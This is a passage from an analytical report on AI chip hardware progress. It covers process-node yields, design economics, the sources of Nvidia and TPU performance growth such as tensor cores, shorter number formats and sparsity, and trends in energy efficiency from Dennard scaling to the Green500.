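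The formula exaggerates the penalty. Defects cluster, so more dies escape them than if they were scattered at random, and designers can build in spares. Nvidia's H100 die has 144 processing blocks, for example, but Nvidia sells it with at most 132 switched on. Google added a redundant row to the matrix unit of Ironwood, its 2025 TPU, as Jouppi and colleagues report. If a GPU could tolerate defects in three quarters of its 800 mm², only the other 200 mm² would have to be free of them, and the yield on the young process would rise from 9% to exp(−0.6), or 55%.

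Another remedy is to build a GPU from smaller dies. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, list better yield among the benefits of multi-die designs. At 0.3 defects per square centimetre, producing two working 400 mm² dies takes about 2,700 mm² of silicon, including the failed dies, while producing one working 800 mm² die takes about 8,800 mm². Nvidia's Blackwell doesn't get this benefit because each of its two dies is already close to the reticle limit.

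AMD's record only partly supports the yield explanation. AMD shipped a 7 nm datacentre GPU with a 331 mm² die in 2018, the same year as the first 7 nm phones. In 2025 it reached 3 nm a year before Nvidia, with a GPU that splits its computing across eight small dies. But AMD's first 5 nm datacentre GPU, also built from small dies, came a year after Nvidia's H100. Schedules also matter. Google needs two to three years to design, manufacture and deploy a TPU, so it has to choose a node long before it knows how well that node will yield.

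### Design costs and small volumes

Companies once had another reason to avoid new nodes for specialised chips, because they sold too few to justify the higher fixed cost. Thompson and Spanuth (2018), in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, put the fixed cost of a specialised chip at about $80 million on the newest node and $30 million on an older one. Spread over 50,000 chips, that is $1,600 or $600 per chip. Over a million chips, it is $80 or $30, a trivial difference for a product that sells for tens of thousands of dollars.

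Thompson and Spanuth also calculated when a specialised chip is worth designing at all. A buyer can get one specialised chip, or spend the same money on a series of CPUs, each better than the last. Let the specialised chip start out S times as fast as the CPU, let λ be the yearly improvement of CPUs, and let r = ln(1 + λ). If the money would pay for T years of CPUs, the specialised chip does more work in total when

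S ≥ (e^(rT) − 1)/(rT).

The length of T depends on sales. Buyers replace a CPU every m years, and each chip of either kind costs κ to manufacture. The CPU's share of fixed costs is assumed to be another κ. With a fixed cost of F spread over N specialised chips,

T = (m/2)(1 + F/(κN)).

Thompson and Spanuth set m at four years, κ at $50 and F at $30 million. They took λ from US price statistics, in which CPU performance per dollar improved 48% a year in 2000–2004 but only 8% a year in 2008–2013. The table gives the number of specialised chips a company would need to make to break even.

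| Initial speed-up | CPUs improving 48% a year | CPUs improving 8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100-fold | 83,000 | 15,000 |
| 10-fold | 167,000 | 27,000 |
| 2-fold | 1,000,000 | 81,000 |

When CPUs improved quickly, they soon overtook a chip designed for one task. Once they slowed, the specialised chip kept its advantage for longer, so far fewer sales were needed to justify it. The direction of this result is convincing, but the lowest sales thresholds are not. With 15,000 chips, T is 82 years, so the calculation includes decades of work from a chip that would already have been scrapped. With a million chips, T is a realistic 3.2 years.

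Thompson and Spanuth predicted from this that computing would fragment. Each user who moves to specialised chips reduces CPU revenue, so CPUs improve more slowly and more users leave. Some applications end up in a "fast lane" with custom hardware, while the rest stay on CPUs that hardly improve. The best candidates for the fast lane do many calculations in parallel, in a predictable order, with few memory accesses and low precision. Neural networks meet most of these conditions.

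The prediction about specialisation has held up well for machine learning, but the accompanying view of process nodes has not. Thompson and Spanuth argued that specialised chips would often be cheapest on older nodes, and many of the experts they interviewed doubted that shrinking transistors beyond 7 nm would be worth the cost. AI chips have since become a mass product, and their buyers now help pay for the newest factories.

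Khan and Mann (2020) were closer to right on this point in *AI Chips*, a report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre on technology and security. They agreed with Thompson and Spanuth that slower CPU progress and rising demand for AI had removed the economic advantage of general-purpose chips. But they argued that leading AI systems need chips that are both specialised and made on a new node, because older transistors use so much electricity. They estimated that training on older AI chips would cost at least ten times as much. Thompson and Spanuth's model includes the purchase price but not electricity, a serious omission for a chip that runs day and night in a datacentre.

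### An older node can still mean a faster chip

TPU v1 used less advanced transistors than the Intel server processors of its day, which were made on a 22 nm process. Yet Google reports that it delivered 80 times the performance per watt of contemporary CPUs when running trained neural networks. Its designers used the silicon for a large grid of multipliers for 8-bit numbers and left out most of what a CPU needs to run other software.

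Khan and Mann convert such gains into years of progress. They equate a chip a thousand times as efficient as a CPU with 26 years of CPU improvement driven by Moore's Law, assuming that CPU efficiency doubles every 2.6 years. If it doubled every two years, the same gain would equal 20 years of improvement.

*Defying Moore*, an article in the *Communications of the ACM*, examines how far design can make up for old transistors. This matters in practice because China can no longer freely buy the most advanced AI chips or the equipment to make them. The article calculates what newer transistors add to a fixed design, and uses simulation to compare specialised 12 nm chips with Nvidia's GPUs.

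The calculation divides a workload's running time into three parts. For a language model, 64% of the time is limited by arithmetic, 26% by memory bandwidth and 10% by delays. Moving a chip of the same size from 12 nm to 3 nm makes the arithmetic 14.5 times faster, because 6.7 times as many circuits fit and each runs about 2.2 times as fast. Memory bandwidth stays the same, since it doesn't depend on the processor's node. If delays shrink with the square root of the extra density, the total speed-up is

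1/(0.26/1 + 0.64/14.5 + 0.10/2.6) ≈ 2.9.

Even infinitely fast arithmetic with no delays would give only a 3.8-fold speed-up (1/0.26). The gain from 7 nm to 3 nm is 1.45-fold. When the researchers applied their method to the step from Nvidia's V100 to its A100, it predicted somewhat larger speed-ups than they measured on five of six applications, so it does not seem to understate the value of hardware improvements. However, it holds memory bandwidth fixed, whereas GPU makers usually increase bandwidth with each generation.

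For the simulation, the researchers designed a family of chips called Galileo, with simple cores and hardware that sends data to where the next calculation needs it. A 498 mm² version had about the same peak speed as the 7 nm A100. On MLPerf, a standard set of machine learning tests, it was on average 2.5 times as fast as the A100 at running trained models and 2.2 times as fast at training, because more of its arithmetic units were in use. An 830 mm² version, at the reticle limit, was 1.4 times as fast as the 5 nm H100 at running trained models and 1.1 times as fast at training.

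These results support the claim that a 12 nm chip could compete with the A100, but they are weak evidence that it could compete with the H100. Galileo has only been simulated, while the Nvidia chips are real products. The larger version of Galileo did worse than the H100 at training BERT, the language model in the test set, because the H100 switched to 8-bit arithmetic. The researchers argue that Galileo could also use 8-bit arithmetic. Its 32 GB of memory, against 80 GB for the H100, would be a handicap with today's much larger models. Nvidia can also improve its own designs on newer nodes. Galileo's training advantage fell from a factor of 2.2 to 1.1 when the competing chip was one node and one design generation newer.

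### Who gets 2 nm and A16 first

AI demand is changing the order in which customers reach a new node. Laurence, in *Apple, Nvidia, AMD : la ruée sur les puces 2 nm*, reports that Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm and MediaTek, like Apple, have raised their 2 nm bookings. The article cites a Taiwanese newspaper's report that several major customers increased their orders by 10–20%, and that TSMC now aims for about 120,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, compared with earlier estimates of 90,000 to 100,000. In July, Sohail (2026) reported in *TSMC's 2nm Production Is In Full Swing* that one plant had reached 20,000 wafers a month.

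Phone makers have a new reason to move to the newest process first, because AI chips have filled the previous one. According to *Cloud AI squeezes 2nm capacity, pressuring mobile SoCs* (Liu, 2026), they are switching their flagship chips to 2 nm partly to escape 3 nm, the most heavily booked process. Cloud companies are now competing for 2 nm capacity as well.

Maretycz claims in *Po raz pierwszy to nie Apple dostaje najnowszą technologię TSMC* that Apple is no longer the first to get TSMC's newest process. This seems to conflict with Apple's reported share of early 2 nm wafers, but both could be true if Apple bought the most wafers and another company's chip was ready sooner. AMD's MI455X, which has 2 nm computing dies, would be the first large datacentre GPU to arrive in the same year as the first processors made on its node.

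The order may reverse at A16, the TSMC process that delivers power from the back of the wafer. TSMC has recommended it for datacentre processors, which need dense power wiring, and trade reports since 2025 have named Nvidia as the first customer. TSMC does not comment on customers' orders, so the reports are unconfirmed.

### What catching up would add

If the lag between phone chips and AI chips stays constant, both improve at the same pace, and today's phones show which transistors AI chips will use in two or three years. If the lag shrinks, AI chips improve faster than phone chips for a while.

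AI chips now have less to gain from catching up to the newest transistors. When logic density doubled every 2.2 years, closing a two-year lag would have increased density by a factor of 2^(2/2.2), or 1.9. With a doubling time of five to seven years, closing even a three-year lag would increase it by a factor of only 1.3 to 1.5.

The gain also comes only once. If the lag fell from three years to zero between 2026 and 2032, AI chips would go through nine years of transistor progress in six. With density doubling every six years, the three extra years of progress would multiply density by 1.4, which adds about 6% a year over the period. The extra growth would stop after 2032, so a forecaster who extended the 2026–2032 trend would overestimate the density of later AI chips.

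## Why have AI chips improved faster than transistors?

Over the past two decades, the peak speed of Nvidia's datacentre GPUs has doubled about every year and a half, while transistor density has grown much more slowly. Designers achieved the extra growth by building circuits that do only matrix arithmetic, using numbers with fewer bits and putting more silicon into each package. They can't repeat most of these steps many times, so the past growth rate is a poor guide to the next decade.

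### How fast have they improved?

The most complete estimate comes from Del Sozzo and colleagues at MIT, who collected the specifications of 102 Nvidia datacentre GPUs released from 2007 to 2025. To each specification they fitted an exponential curve,

Y = α·e^(βt),

where t is the year of release and e^β − 1 is the growth per year. FP16 performance grew 62.3% a year, and FP32 performance grew 51.4%. When they kept only the fastest GPU of each year, FP16 growth rose to 68.7%.

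These are peak rates, which Nvidia calculates from the highest clock speed. A chip can hold that speed only briefly before it draws too much power. Nvidia's GPUs had no FP16 hardware before 2016, so the FP16 series uses FP32 speeds for earlier years. From 2017 on, it gives the speed of tensor cores, units that multiply whole matrices. From 2020 on, the FP32 series gives tensor core speeds for TF32, a format with only 19 bits.

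Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) gives a much slower rate, with a doubling time of 2.3 years. It covers 47 AI chips, 45 of them with FP32 data. *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* (Rahman, 2024) gives the same doubling time for FP16 in a larger dataset. Both analyses treat tensor cores as an extra gain on top of the trend.

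| Estimate | Sample and period | Number format | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 102 Nvidia GPUs, 2007–2025 | FP16, with FP32 before 2016 | 62% | 1.43 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 102 Nvidia GPUs, 2007–2025 | FP32, with TF32 from 2020 | 51% | 1.67 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Best Nvidia GPU of each year (18 GPUs), 2007–2025 | FP16, with FP32 before 2016 | 69% | 1.32 years |
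| Epoch AI, 2023 | 45 AI chips, 2010–2023 | FP32, no tensor cores | 35% | 2.3 years |
| Rahman | Over 170 AI chips, to 2024 | FP16, no tensor cores | 36% | 2.3 years |
| Epoch AI's overview | Leading AI chips, since 2015 | Not stated | 60% | 1.5 years |

Del Sozzo and colleagues give two reasons for the gap. Epoch AI's sample includes many rarely used chips, so its trend differs from the trend for the GPUs most AI developers buy. Epoch AI also treats tensor cores separately from ordinary cores, although the two compete for space on the chip.

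The treatment of tensor cores can explain nearly the whole gap. Suppose performance grew by Rahman's 36% every year from 2007 to 2025 and also jumped tenfold in 2017, which is roughly the advantage that Epoch AI gives tensor cores running FP16 over ordinary FP32. An exponential fitted to one chip per year would then have the exponent

β = ln 1.36 + (45/570) × ln 10 ≈ 0.307 + 0.182 = 0.489.

A jump of one unit at that point in the series gives a least-squares fit a slope of 45/570. The result is growth of 63% a year and a doubling time of 1.4 years, almost exactly the MIT estimate. Epoch AI's newer figure of 1.6 times a year since 2015 is also close to MIT's because its period includes the arrival of tensor cores.

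Treating the gain from tensor cores as a single jump is a simplification, because their advantage kept growing. It averages about eightfold across chips but reaches fifteenfold on the H100. The V100 of 2017, the first GPU with tensor cores, had a peak of 125 trillion FLOP/s in FP16. Nvidia's fastest GPU of 2025 reaches 2,250 trillion, an 18-fold gain in eight years. That is 44% a year, or a doubling every 1.9 years. For forecasts at a fixed number format, this is a better starting point than a doubling time of 1.43 years, which includes the one-time gain from introducing tensor cores.

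### How a tensor core saves work

An ordinary core can multiply two numbers and add a third with one instruction. It first has to fetch and decode the instruction and fetch the three numbers. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023), a talk by Nvidia's chief scientist, gives the energy for these steps as 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) and for the 16-bit arithmetic as 1.5 picojoules, both on an old 45 nm process. Less than 5% of the energy therefore goes into the calculation.

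Nvidia's first tensor cores multiplied two 4×4 matrices and added a third in each clock cycle. Each of the 16 results takes four multiply-adds, so the whole step takes 64. An ordinary core would need 64 instructions and fetch 192 numbers. The tensor core needs only the 48 numbers in the three matrices, because it uses most of them several times. According to Dally, the overhead falls from 2,000% of the energy used for arithmetic to 22%. The same energy can therefore do about 17 times as much arithmetic.

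Comparing AMD's chips with Nvidia's suggests that the first tensor cores, Nvidia's matrix units, made FP16 computation about five times as fast. In 2017 AMD's best datacentre GPU had no matrix units, and Nvidia's V100 was 5.1 times as fast in FP16. AMD added matrix units in 2020 and was 12% ahead of Nvidia by 2025. The comparison is rough because the two companies' chips also differed in other ways.

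Nvidia has also taken chip space from other uses. Scientific simulations often need 64-bit numbers, but neural networks don't. The B300, Nvidia's top GPU of 2025, has so few 64-bit units that AMD's rival chip is 63 times as fast in that format. Del Sozzo and colleagues presume that Nvidia used the transistors this freed for shorter formats.

Reducing instruction overhead further would save little energy. If the overhead is 22% of the energy used for arithmetic, eliminating it would allow only 1.22 times as much arithmetic for the same energy.

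### Shorter numbers and skipped zeros

Halving the length of numbers more than halves the circuitry needed to multiply them, because a multiplier's area grows roughly with the square of the number of bits. In Dally's figures for a 45 nm process, an FP32 multiplier and adder together occupy about 11,900 square micrometres, and an FP16 pair occupies about 3,000, or roughly a quarter as much. In practice, though, halving the bits usually only doubles the chip's speed, because the chip also has to store and move the numbers, and the amount of data only halves.

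Shrinking numbers from 32 bits to 4 takes three halvings, which together make chips eight times faster. Only two more halvings are possible, from 4 bits to 1. Epoch AI sees little or no room for further shrinking.

Better 4-bit formats could still help. Dally shows that spacing the sixteen values logarithmically instead of evenly cuts the worst rounding error from 33% to 9%. Using a separate scale factor for each group of 16 to 64 numbers also preserves accuracy. Such methods could let developers use 4 bits where they now need 8, but they don't make a 4-bit operation faster.

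Structured sparsity is a way to skip multiplications by zero. Developers can set many of a trained network's weights (its learned numbers) to zero with little loss of accuracy. Since the A100 of 2020, Nvidia's tensor cores have been able to skip these zeros if they make up at least two of every four neighbouring weights. This doubles the peak rate, but only for networks that fit the pattern. Including this speedup shortens the MIT estimate of the FP16 doubling time from 1.43 to 1.27 years.

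Shorter number formats raise a chip's peak rate more than they speed up real workloads. The H100's peak 8-bit rate is 6.3 times the A100's peak 16-bit rate. Nvidia reported that the H100 ran MLPerf training tests up to 6.7 times as fast as the first A100 entries, but new software alone had made the A100 up to 2.5 times as fast. If both maximums come from the same test, the H100 itself contributed a factor of only 2.7. Epoch AI noted in 2023 that training often uses longer formats than running a finished model does. Peak FP4 rates are therefore a poor measure of progress in training hardware.

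### A thousandfold gain, factor by factor

Nvidia's 2016 P100 had a peak of 19 trillion FLOP/s in FP16. Nvidia advertised 20,000 trillion FLOP/s for the 2024 B200 in FP4 with sparsity, about 1,050 times as much. The table splits this gain into factors, with the A100 as an intermediate step. In FP16 without sparsity, the advertised rates are 312 trillion FLOP/s for the A100 and 2,500 trillion for the B200.

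| Source of the gain | Period | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter numbers, from 16 bits to 4 | 2016–2024 | 4 |
| Structured sparsity | 2016–2024 | 2 |
| Transistor density | 2016–2020 | 3.14 |
| Tensor cores, die area and clock speed | 2016–2020 | 5.23 |
| Transistor density | 2020–2024 | 1.98 |
| Silicon area, through a second die | 2020–2024 | 1.94 |
| More arithmetic per transistor, and clock speed | 2020–2024 | 2.09 |
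| All factors multiplied | 2016–2024 | about 1,050 |

The density factor for 2016–2020 is the least certain because it compares the logic density of TSMC's N16 and N7 processes, not the density of the two chips. If it is too high, the factor of 5.23 is too low, and vice versa. On a logarithmic scale, density accounts for about 26% of the total gain, the second die for 10%, and shorter number formats and sparsity for 30%. The remaining 34% comes mostly from tensor cores and other design changes, and partly from higher clock speeds and, before 2020, a larger die.

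Nvidia was already selling GPUs with two dies in the 2010s, but on boards such as the K80 the dies communicated through a relatively slow switch. The two dies in Blackwell (2024) have a custom link instead. The MIT researchers count every multi-die GPU as a single GPU, so part of the growth they measured comes from adding dies.

Higher power has also helped by letting more transistors switch at higher clock speeds. The rated power of Nvidia's best GPUs rose from 171 watts in 2007 to 1,100 watts in 2025, or 8.6% a year. Their FP16 performance grew 69% a year in total and 55% a year per watt.

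Dally himself attributes much less of the improvement to transistors. The peak rate of Nvidia's chips also grew about a thousandfold from the K20X of 2012 to the H100. Dally attributes a factor of 16 to number formats, 12.5 to complex instructions such as tensor core instructions, 2 to sparsity and only 2.5 to the manufacturing process. Yet logic density rose nearly fivefold just between TSMC's 16 nm and 5 nm processes.

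Dally gives no derivation, but the factor of 16 looks like the reduction in multiplier area, since the area falls to a quarter each time the number of bits is halved (from 32 to 16 to 8). The 2.5 may count only the energy saved by newer transistors. The two ways of counting differ in whether they treat the transistors inside a tensor core as a gain from manufacturing or from design. Designers had to find a good use for the extra transistors, but they could not have built so many tensor cores without them.

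### Huang's law

"Huang's law" is named after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The Chip Letter's *There's a new law going on* quotes a 2020 version from the Wall Street Journal, in which the performance of AI chips more than doubles every two years. In 2024, Huang claimed a thousandfold gain in eight years, which means doubling every 0.8 years, based on the same P100 and B200 figures as the table above.

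Del Sozzo and colleagues object that this version compares only five GPUs and mixes number formats. Without the shorter number formats and sparsity, the gain is 132-fold, with a doubling time of 1.1 years. This is still faster than the MIT trend because the comparison starts a year before tensor cores arrived. Shorter number formats contributed a factor of four, and gaining another factor of four this way over the next eight years would require one-bit arithmetic.

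The B300 shows how misleading Huang's measure can be. The chip's peak in FP4 without sparsity is 14,000 trillion FLOP/s, compared with an advertised 10,000 trillion for the B200, so by that measure Nvidia's GPUs improved by 40% in a year. In FP16, however, the B300's peak is 2,250 trillion FLOP/s, no higher than the B200's.

Merritt's *Heeding Huang's Law*, an article on Nvidia's blog, says that engineers a generation ago could rely on transistors getting smaller and faster, but that each new processor now takes ingenuity and new inventions.

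### Do the gains from specialisation run out?

Designers can arrange a calculation on a fixed number of transistors in only a limited number of ways. Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019), in *The Accelerator Wall*, concluded that a specialised chip soon approaches the best possible design and afterwards improves only as fast as its transistors, so it stops improving when they do.

To test this, they defined the specialisation return as

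specialisation return = total gain / gain expected from the chip's physical properties.

They estimated the expected gain with a model that accounts for transistor count, clock speed and power, based on the datasheets of 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs. In the model, an 800 mm² chip with 5 nm transistors could do about 1,000 times the work of a small 45 nm chip, but only about 300 times if limited to 800 watts.

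| Specialised chips | Total gain | Specialisation return |
|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin miners, 2012–2016, calculations per mm² | 510-fold | 1.7 |
| Video decoders, 2006–2017, pixels per second | up to 64-fold | below 1 for the fastest |
| GPUs running games, 2011–2017, frames per second | 4.2- to 5.9-fold | 0.95 to 1.44 |

In all three cases, nearly the whole gain came from better and more numerous transistors. But neural networks give designers more freedom. A Bitcoin miner computes one fixed function, which is one reason its design hardly changed after a few early optimisations, according to the blog Computer Architecture Today. A miner also can't round its numbers, whereas a neural network still works with 8-bit or even 4-bit numbers.

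Even so, Nvidia's GPUs show signs of diminishing returns. At a fixed number format, the performance gain not explained by transistor density or the second die fell from a factor of 5.2 in 2016–2020 to 2.1 in 2020–2024. The earlier figure somewhat overstates the contribution of design because it also includes the effect of a larger die.

Google's engineers disagree with Fuchs and Wentzlaff. Jouppi and colleagues write that TPUs have "hurdled" the accelerator wall, because the peak performance of Google's largest TPU system grew about 3,600-fold from TPU v2 in 2017 to Ironwood in 2025. They describe this as nearly 100% a year, but a 3,600-fold gain in eight years is 178% a year. The gain breaks down as follows:

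3,600 ≈ 36 × 2 × 16 × 3.1.

The factor of 36 comes from the growth in the number of chips per system, from 256 to 9,216, and the factor of 2 comes from using 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers. Each chip also does 16 times as much 16-bit arithmetic per clock cycle and runs at 3.1 times the clock speed. The last two factors are inferred from Google's peak rates and the size of its multiplier grids. They are based on Ironwood's 8-bit grids because those imply a plausible clock speed of 2.2 GHz, whereas the 16-bit grids in the same table imply 4.4 GHz.

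Only the improvement of the single chip is relevant to the accelerator wall. From TPU v2 to Ironwood, the 16-bit peak speed of a single TPU chip rose about 50-fold, or 63% a year, compared with 44% a year for Nvidia's best GPUs over the same eight years. Part of the faster growth was catching up, since TPU v2 had little more than a third of the V100's peak speed, while Ironwood, at 2,307 trillion FLOP/s, slightly exceeds the B300.

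The 50-fold gain is consistent with the argument of Fuchs and Wentzlaff, who asked how much a chip can improve when its transistors do not. Jouppi and colleagues explain that TPUs evolved mainly by gaining more and larger components, and they credit denser logic for the bigger multiplier grids. Ironwood also has two computing dies. Chips should improve this way if most of their gains depend on transistors. Google might also have increased the arithmetic per transistor, but the paper gives no transistor counts, so we can't tell from its data.

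Google's TPUs are evidence that a specialised chip can remain useful when algorithms change. The design of TPU v2 predates the Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. Transformers now make up 74% of Google's TPU workload, and Ironwood, a later TPU, still has essentially the same design as v2.

### Which gains can continue?

Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that the growth they measured will last, because much of it came from short-term solutions such as using number formats with fewer bits and putting multiple dies in a chip. Adding dies can continue for some time, but each one needs more silicon and power, so it is similar to buying a second chip. Transistor density can also keep rising, but more slowly than AI chip performance has.

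By a rough calculation, increases in transistor density and silicon area alone could double peak performance at a fixed number format every 2.2 to 2.6 years. This assumes that density doubles every five to seven years and that the silicon area per package doubles every four, as it did from the A100 to the B200. The number of transistors per package then grows 31–37% a year, and peak performance grows at the same rate if clock speed and arithmetic per transistor stay constant. That rate is close to the trend Epoch AI found when it left tensor cores out.

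Another invention as valuable as the tensor core would raise growth to 65–72% a year, about as fast as in the past, because a tenfold gain spread over ten years is an extra factor of 1.26 a year. Dally's list of future directions includes logarithmic numbers, more sparsity and more efficient data movement, but none of these is an obvious source of another tenfold gain.

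## Is computing still becoming more energy-efficient?

Chips still do more computation per unit of energy every year, but the improvement has slowed since about 2000. For a given number format, efficiency now doubles every two and a half to three years, compared with about every year and a half over the previous half-century. AI chips have improved faster than that by using tensor cores and number formats with fewer bits. But their total electricity use has risen because AI companies add computing capacity faster than efficiency improves.

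The usual measure of efficiency is FLOP/s per watt. A watt is one joule per second, so this equals the number of operations a chip does per joule of energy.

### Dennard scaling

A transistor uses energy mainly when it switches. Its gate stores a small electric charge, which has to fill and drain as the signal changes. If C is the capacitance (how much charge the gate stores per volt), V the supply voltage and f the clock frequency, the power used for switching is

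P = C·V²·f.

In 1974 Robert Dennard and his colleagues worked out what happens to this power when engineers shrink a transistor and lower its voltage in step. Suppose they divide every length by k. Capacitance is proportional to the gate's area divided by the thickness of the insulator under it, so it falls to (1/k²)/(1/k) = 1/k of its old value. Dividing the voltage by k as well keeps the electric field inside the transistor constant. The smaller transistor switches k times as fast, so the clock can run at k·f. The new power is

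P′ = (C/k)·(V/k)²·(k·f) = P/k².

Power per transistor falls by a factor of k², while the number of transistors per square millimetre rises by k², so the chip produces no more heat per square millimetre than before. In a traditional generation, k was about 1.4, which gave designers twice as many transistors and a 40% faster clock for the same power. The energy of one switching event, C·V², fell by k³, or a factor of 2.8.

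### When voltage stopped falling

A transistor that is switched off still leaks a little current. This leakage grows exponentially as engineers lower the threshold voltage, the voltage at which the transistor turns on, so they had to stop lowering it. The supply voltage has to stay well above the threshold for the transistor to switch quickly. Leakage also heats the chip, and a hotter chip leaks more.

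The table shows one generation with k = 1.41, with and without falling voltage. Each entry is the new value divided by the old one.

| | Dennard scaling | Fixed voltage, faster clock | Fixed voltage and clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacitance | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Voltage | 0.71 | 1 | 1 |
| Clock frequency | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1 |
| Power per transistor | 0.5 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Transistors per mm² | 2 | 2 | 2 |
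| Power per mm² | 1 | 2 | 1.41 |
| Switching events per joule | 2.8 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

With voltage fixed and clock speeds still rising, heat per square millimetre would have doubled with every chip generation. Intel reached this heat limit, known as the "power wall", in 2004 and cancelled two processors, Tejas and Jayhawk. CPU clock speeds levelled off around 2005, and manufacturers began putting several processing cores on each chip instead.

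Even with a fixed clock, heat per square millimetre rises by 41% per generation. If the cooling can't remove more heat than before, only 1/1.41, or 71%, of the chip can run at full speed at once, and after two generations only half can. "Dark silicon" is the part of a chip that has to stay off so that the rest can run at its normal voltage without exceeding the power limit. In 2011 several research groups projected that 50–80% of a chip might be dark at the 8 nm node. The simple calculation above gives a similar result: 82% of the chip would be dark after five generations, roughly the distance from 45 nm to 8 nm.

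Dark silicon makes specialised circuits more worthwhile. When power is scarcer than chip area, a designer loses little by including a unit that sits idle most of the time, as long as it saves energy when it runs. Tensor cores are one example. By Dally's figures, they do about 17 times as much arithmetic as ordinary cores for the same energy.

Between Nvidia's A100 (2020) and B200 (2024), power per transistor fell by less than Dennard scaling would predict. Nvidia rates the A100 at 400 watts and the B200 at about 1,000 watts. Power rose 2.5-fold while the number of transistors rose 3.8-fold, so power per transistor fell to 65% of its old value. Transistor density doubled. Dennard scaling would therefore have cut power per transistor to 50%, while shrinking transistors at a fixed voltage and clock speed would have cut it to 71%, which is much closer to the actual figure. Power per square millimetre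 rose by about 29%.

### Koomey's law

In 2010 Jonathan Koomey, who studies computers' energy use, reported that computations per joule had doubled every 1.57 years since the 1950s. The trend, now called Koomey's law, began before integrated circuits existed, so Dennard scaling can explain only part of it. In 2016 Koomey and Samuel Naffziger of AMD re-examined the data and found that the doubling time had lengthened to 2.6 years after 2000.

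Over ten years the two rates give

2^(10/1.57) ≈ 83 and 2^(10/2.6) ≈ 14.

After a decade at the slower rate, a calculation takes nearly six times as much energy as it would have at the old rate. Koomey compares a 100-fold efficiency gain per decade at the old rate with a 16-fold gain at the slower one, because he rounds the doubling times to 1.5 and 2.5 years.

The slower rate is still better than shrinking transistors alone would deliver. At a fixed voltage, shrinking improves efficiency by a factor of 1.41 per generation, so efficiency doubles every four years if a generation takes two years. Voltage must therefore have kept falling a little, or designers must have saved energy in other ways.

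Some products have improved much faster. AMD reported that its laptop processors became 31.7 times as efficient between 2014 and 2020, a doubling every 1.2 years. Koomey reviewed the data and confirmed that the company had beaten its target. But AMD measured typical use, in which a laptop processor is idle most of the time, so cutting idle power helped a lot. Cutting idle power would save much less in an AI chip that trains models day and night.

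### How fast have AI chips improved?

Published estimates of the growth in AI chips' energy efficiency range from 26% to 55% a year. The growth rates in the first two rows are calculated from the doubling times.

| Estimate | Sample and period | Number format | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 | 43 AI chips, 2010–2023 | FP32, no tensor cores | 26% | 3.0 years |
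| Epoch AI, 2023 | General GPUs, 2006–2021 | FP32 | 29% | 2.7 years |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Leading AI chips, to 2024 | Not stated | 40% | 2 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Best Nvidia GPU of each year, 2007–2025 | FP16, with FP32 before 2016 | 55% | 1.57 years |

The third row comes from Rahman (2024), *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, which correctly gives the doubling time as two years. Epoch AI's 2026 overview wrongly pairs 40% a year with a doubling time of 2.7 years. The 40% probably comes from Rahman, and the 2.7 years may come from the 2023 study's result for general GPUs.

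In Epoch AI's trend for leading chips up to 2024, energy efficiency rose 40% a year, doubling about every two years. For more recent chips, a doubling time of 2.7 years is the better figure. According to the same Epoch AI overview, the B200 does roughly three times as much computation per watt as the A100. That is an improvement of 32% a year, or a doubling every 2.5 years. At 40% a year, the B200 would have been 3.8 times as efficient as the A100.

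The efficiency gain in FP16 is even smaller for the newest GPU, the B300. Rahman puts the 2022 H100's peak at 1.4 trillion FLOP/s per watt. The B300, from 2025, has a peak of 2,250 trillion FLOP/s and a rated power of 1,100 watts, or 2.0 trillion FLOP/s per watt. Efficiency therefore rose about 13% a year over three years, and the B300 is slightly less efficient than the B200. Meta's AI chip, MTIA, had already reached 2.1 trillion in 2024. In FP4, however, the B300 does 12.7 trillion FLOP/s per watt, about six times its FP16 figure.

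The MIT estimate of 55.4% a year has the same doubling time as Koomey's original law, 1.57 years, but it doesn't mean that AI chips have escaped the slowdown. It includes the one-time jump from tensor cores, which adds about 0.182 to the yearly exponent, as in the earlier calculation for peak speed. Removing it leaves

β = ln 1.554 − 0.182 ≈ 0.441 − 0.182 = 0.259,

which is growth of 30% a year and a doubling time of 2.7 years.

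### A check from supercomputers

Supercomputers offer a cleaner test, because operators measure the power of a working machine instead of relying on a chip's datasheet. The Green500 list ranks the world's 500 fastest supercomputers by the FLOP/s per watt they achieve when solving a large system of linear equations in 64-bit numbers. According to Wikipedia's *Green500*, the leader in November 2012 achieved 2.5 billion FLOP/s per watt. TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) gives 73.3 billion for KAIROS, a French machine that uses Nvidia Hopper chips and first appeared on the list in November 2025. Efficiency therefore rose 29-fold in 13 years, or 30% a year, doubling every 2.7 years.

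Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) reports that the ten most efficient machines in the ranking kept their positions between June and November 2026. Only 27 new machines entered the wider list, the fewest ever. The list's organisers attribute this to AI companies buying up memory and other components, and deny that technical progress has slowed, according to ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026). The ten most efficient machines in June all used Nvidia's Hopper chips or AMD's MI300A, and none used Blackwell.

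The Green500 also doesn't capture most of what AI chips gain from short number formats. A companion benchmark lets machines do much of the work in shorter formats and then correct the result to 64-bit accuracy. The American supercomputer El Capitan runs 9.6 times as fast on this test as on the ordinary one, and a Japanese machine with B200 chips runs 24.4 times as fast. LineShine, the Chinese machine that now leads the speed ranking, runs only 3.6 times as fast, largely because it uses CPUs without AI chips or other accelerators.

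The difference in efficiency between two supercomputers can depend heavily on the number format. In 64-bit arithmetic, El Capitan does 61 billion FLOP/s per watt and LineShine 52 billion, so El Capitan is 17% more efficient. With shorter numbers, El Capitan is three times as efficient as LineShine, assuming each machine draws the same power in both tests.

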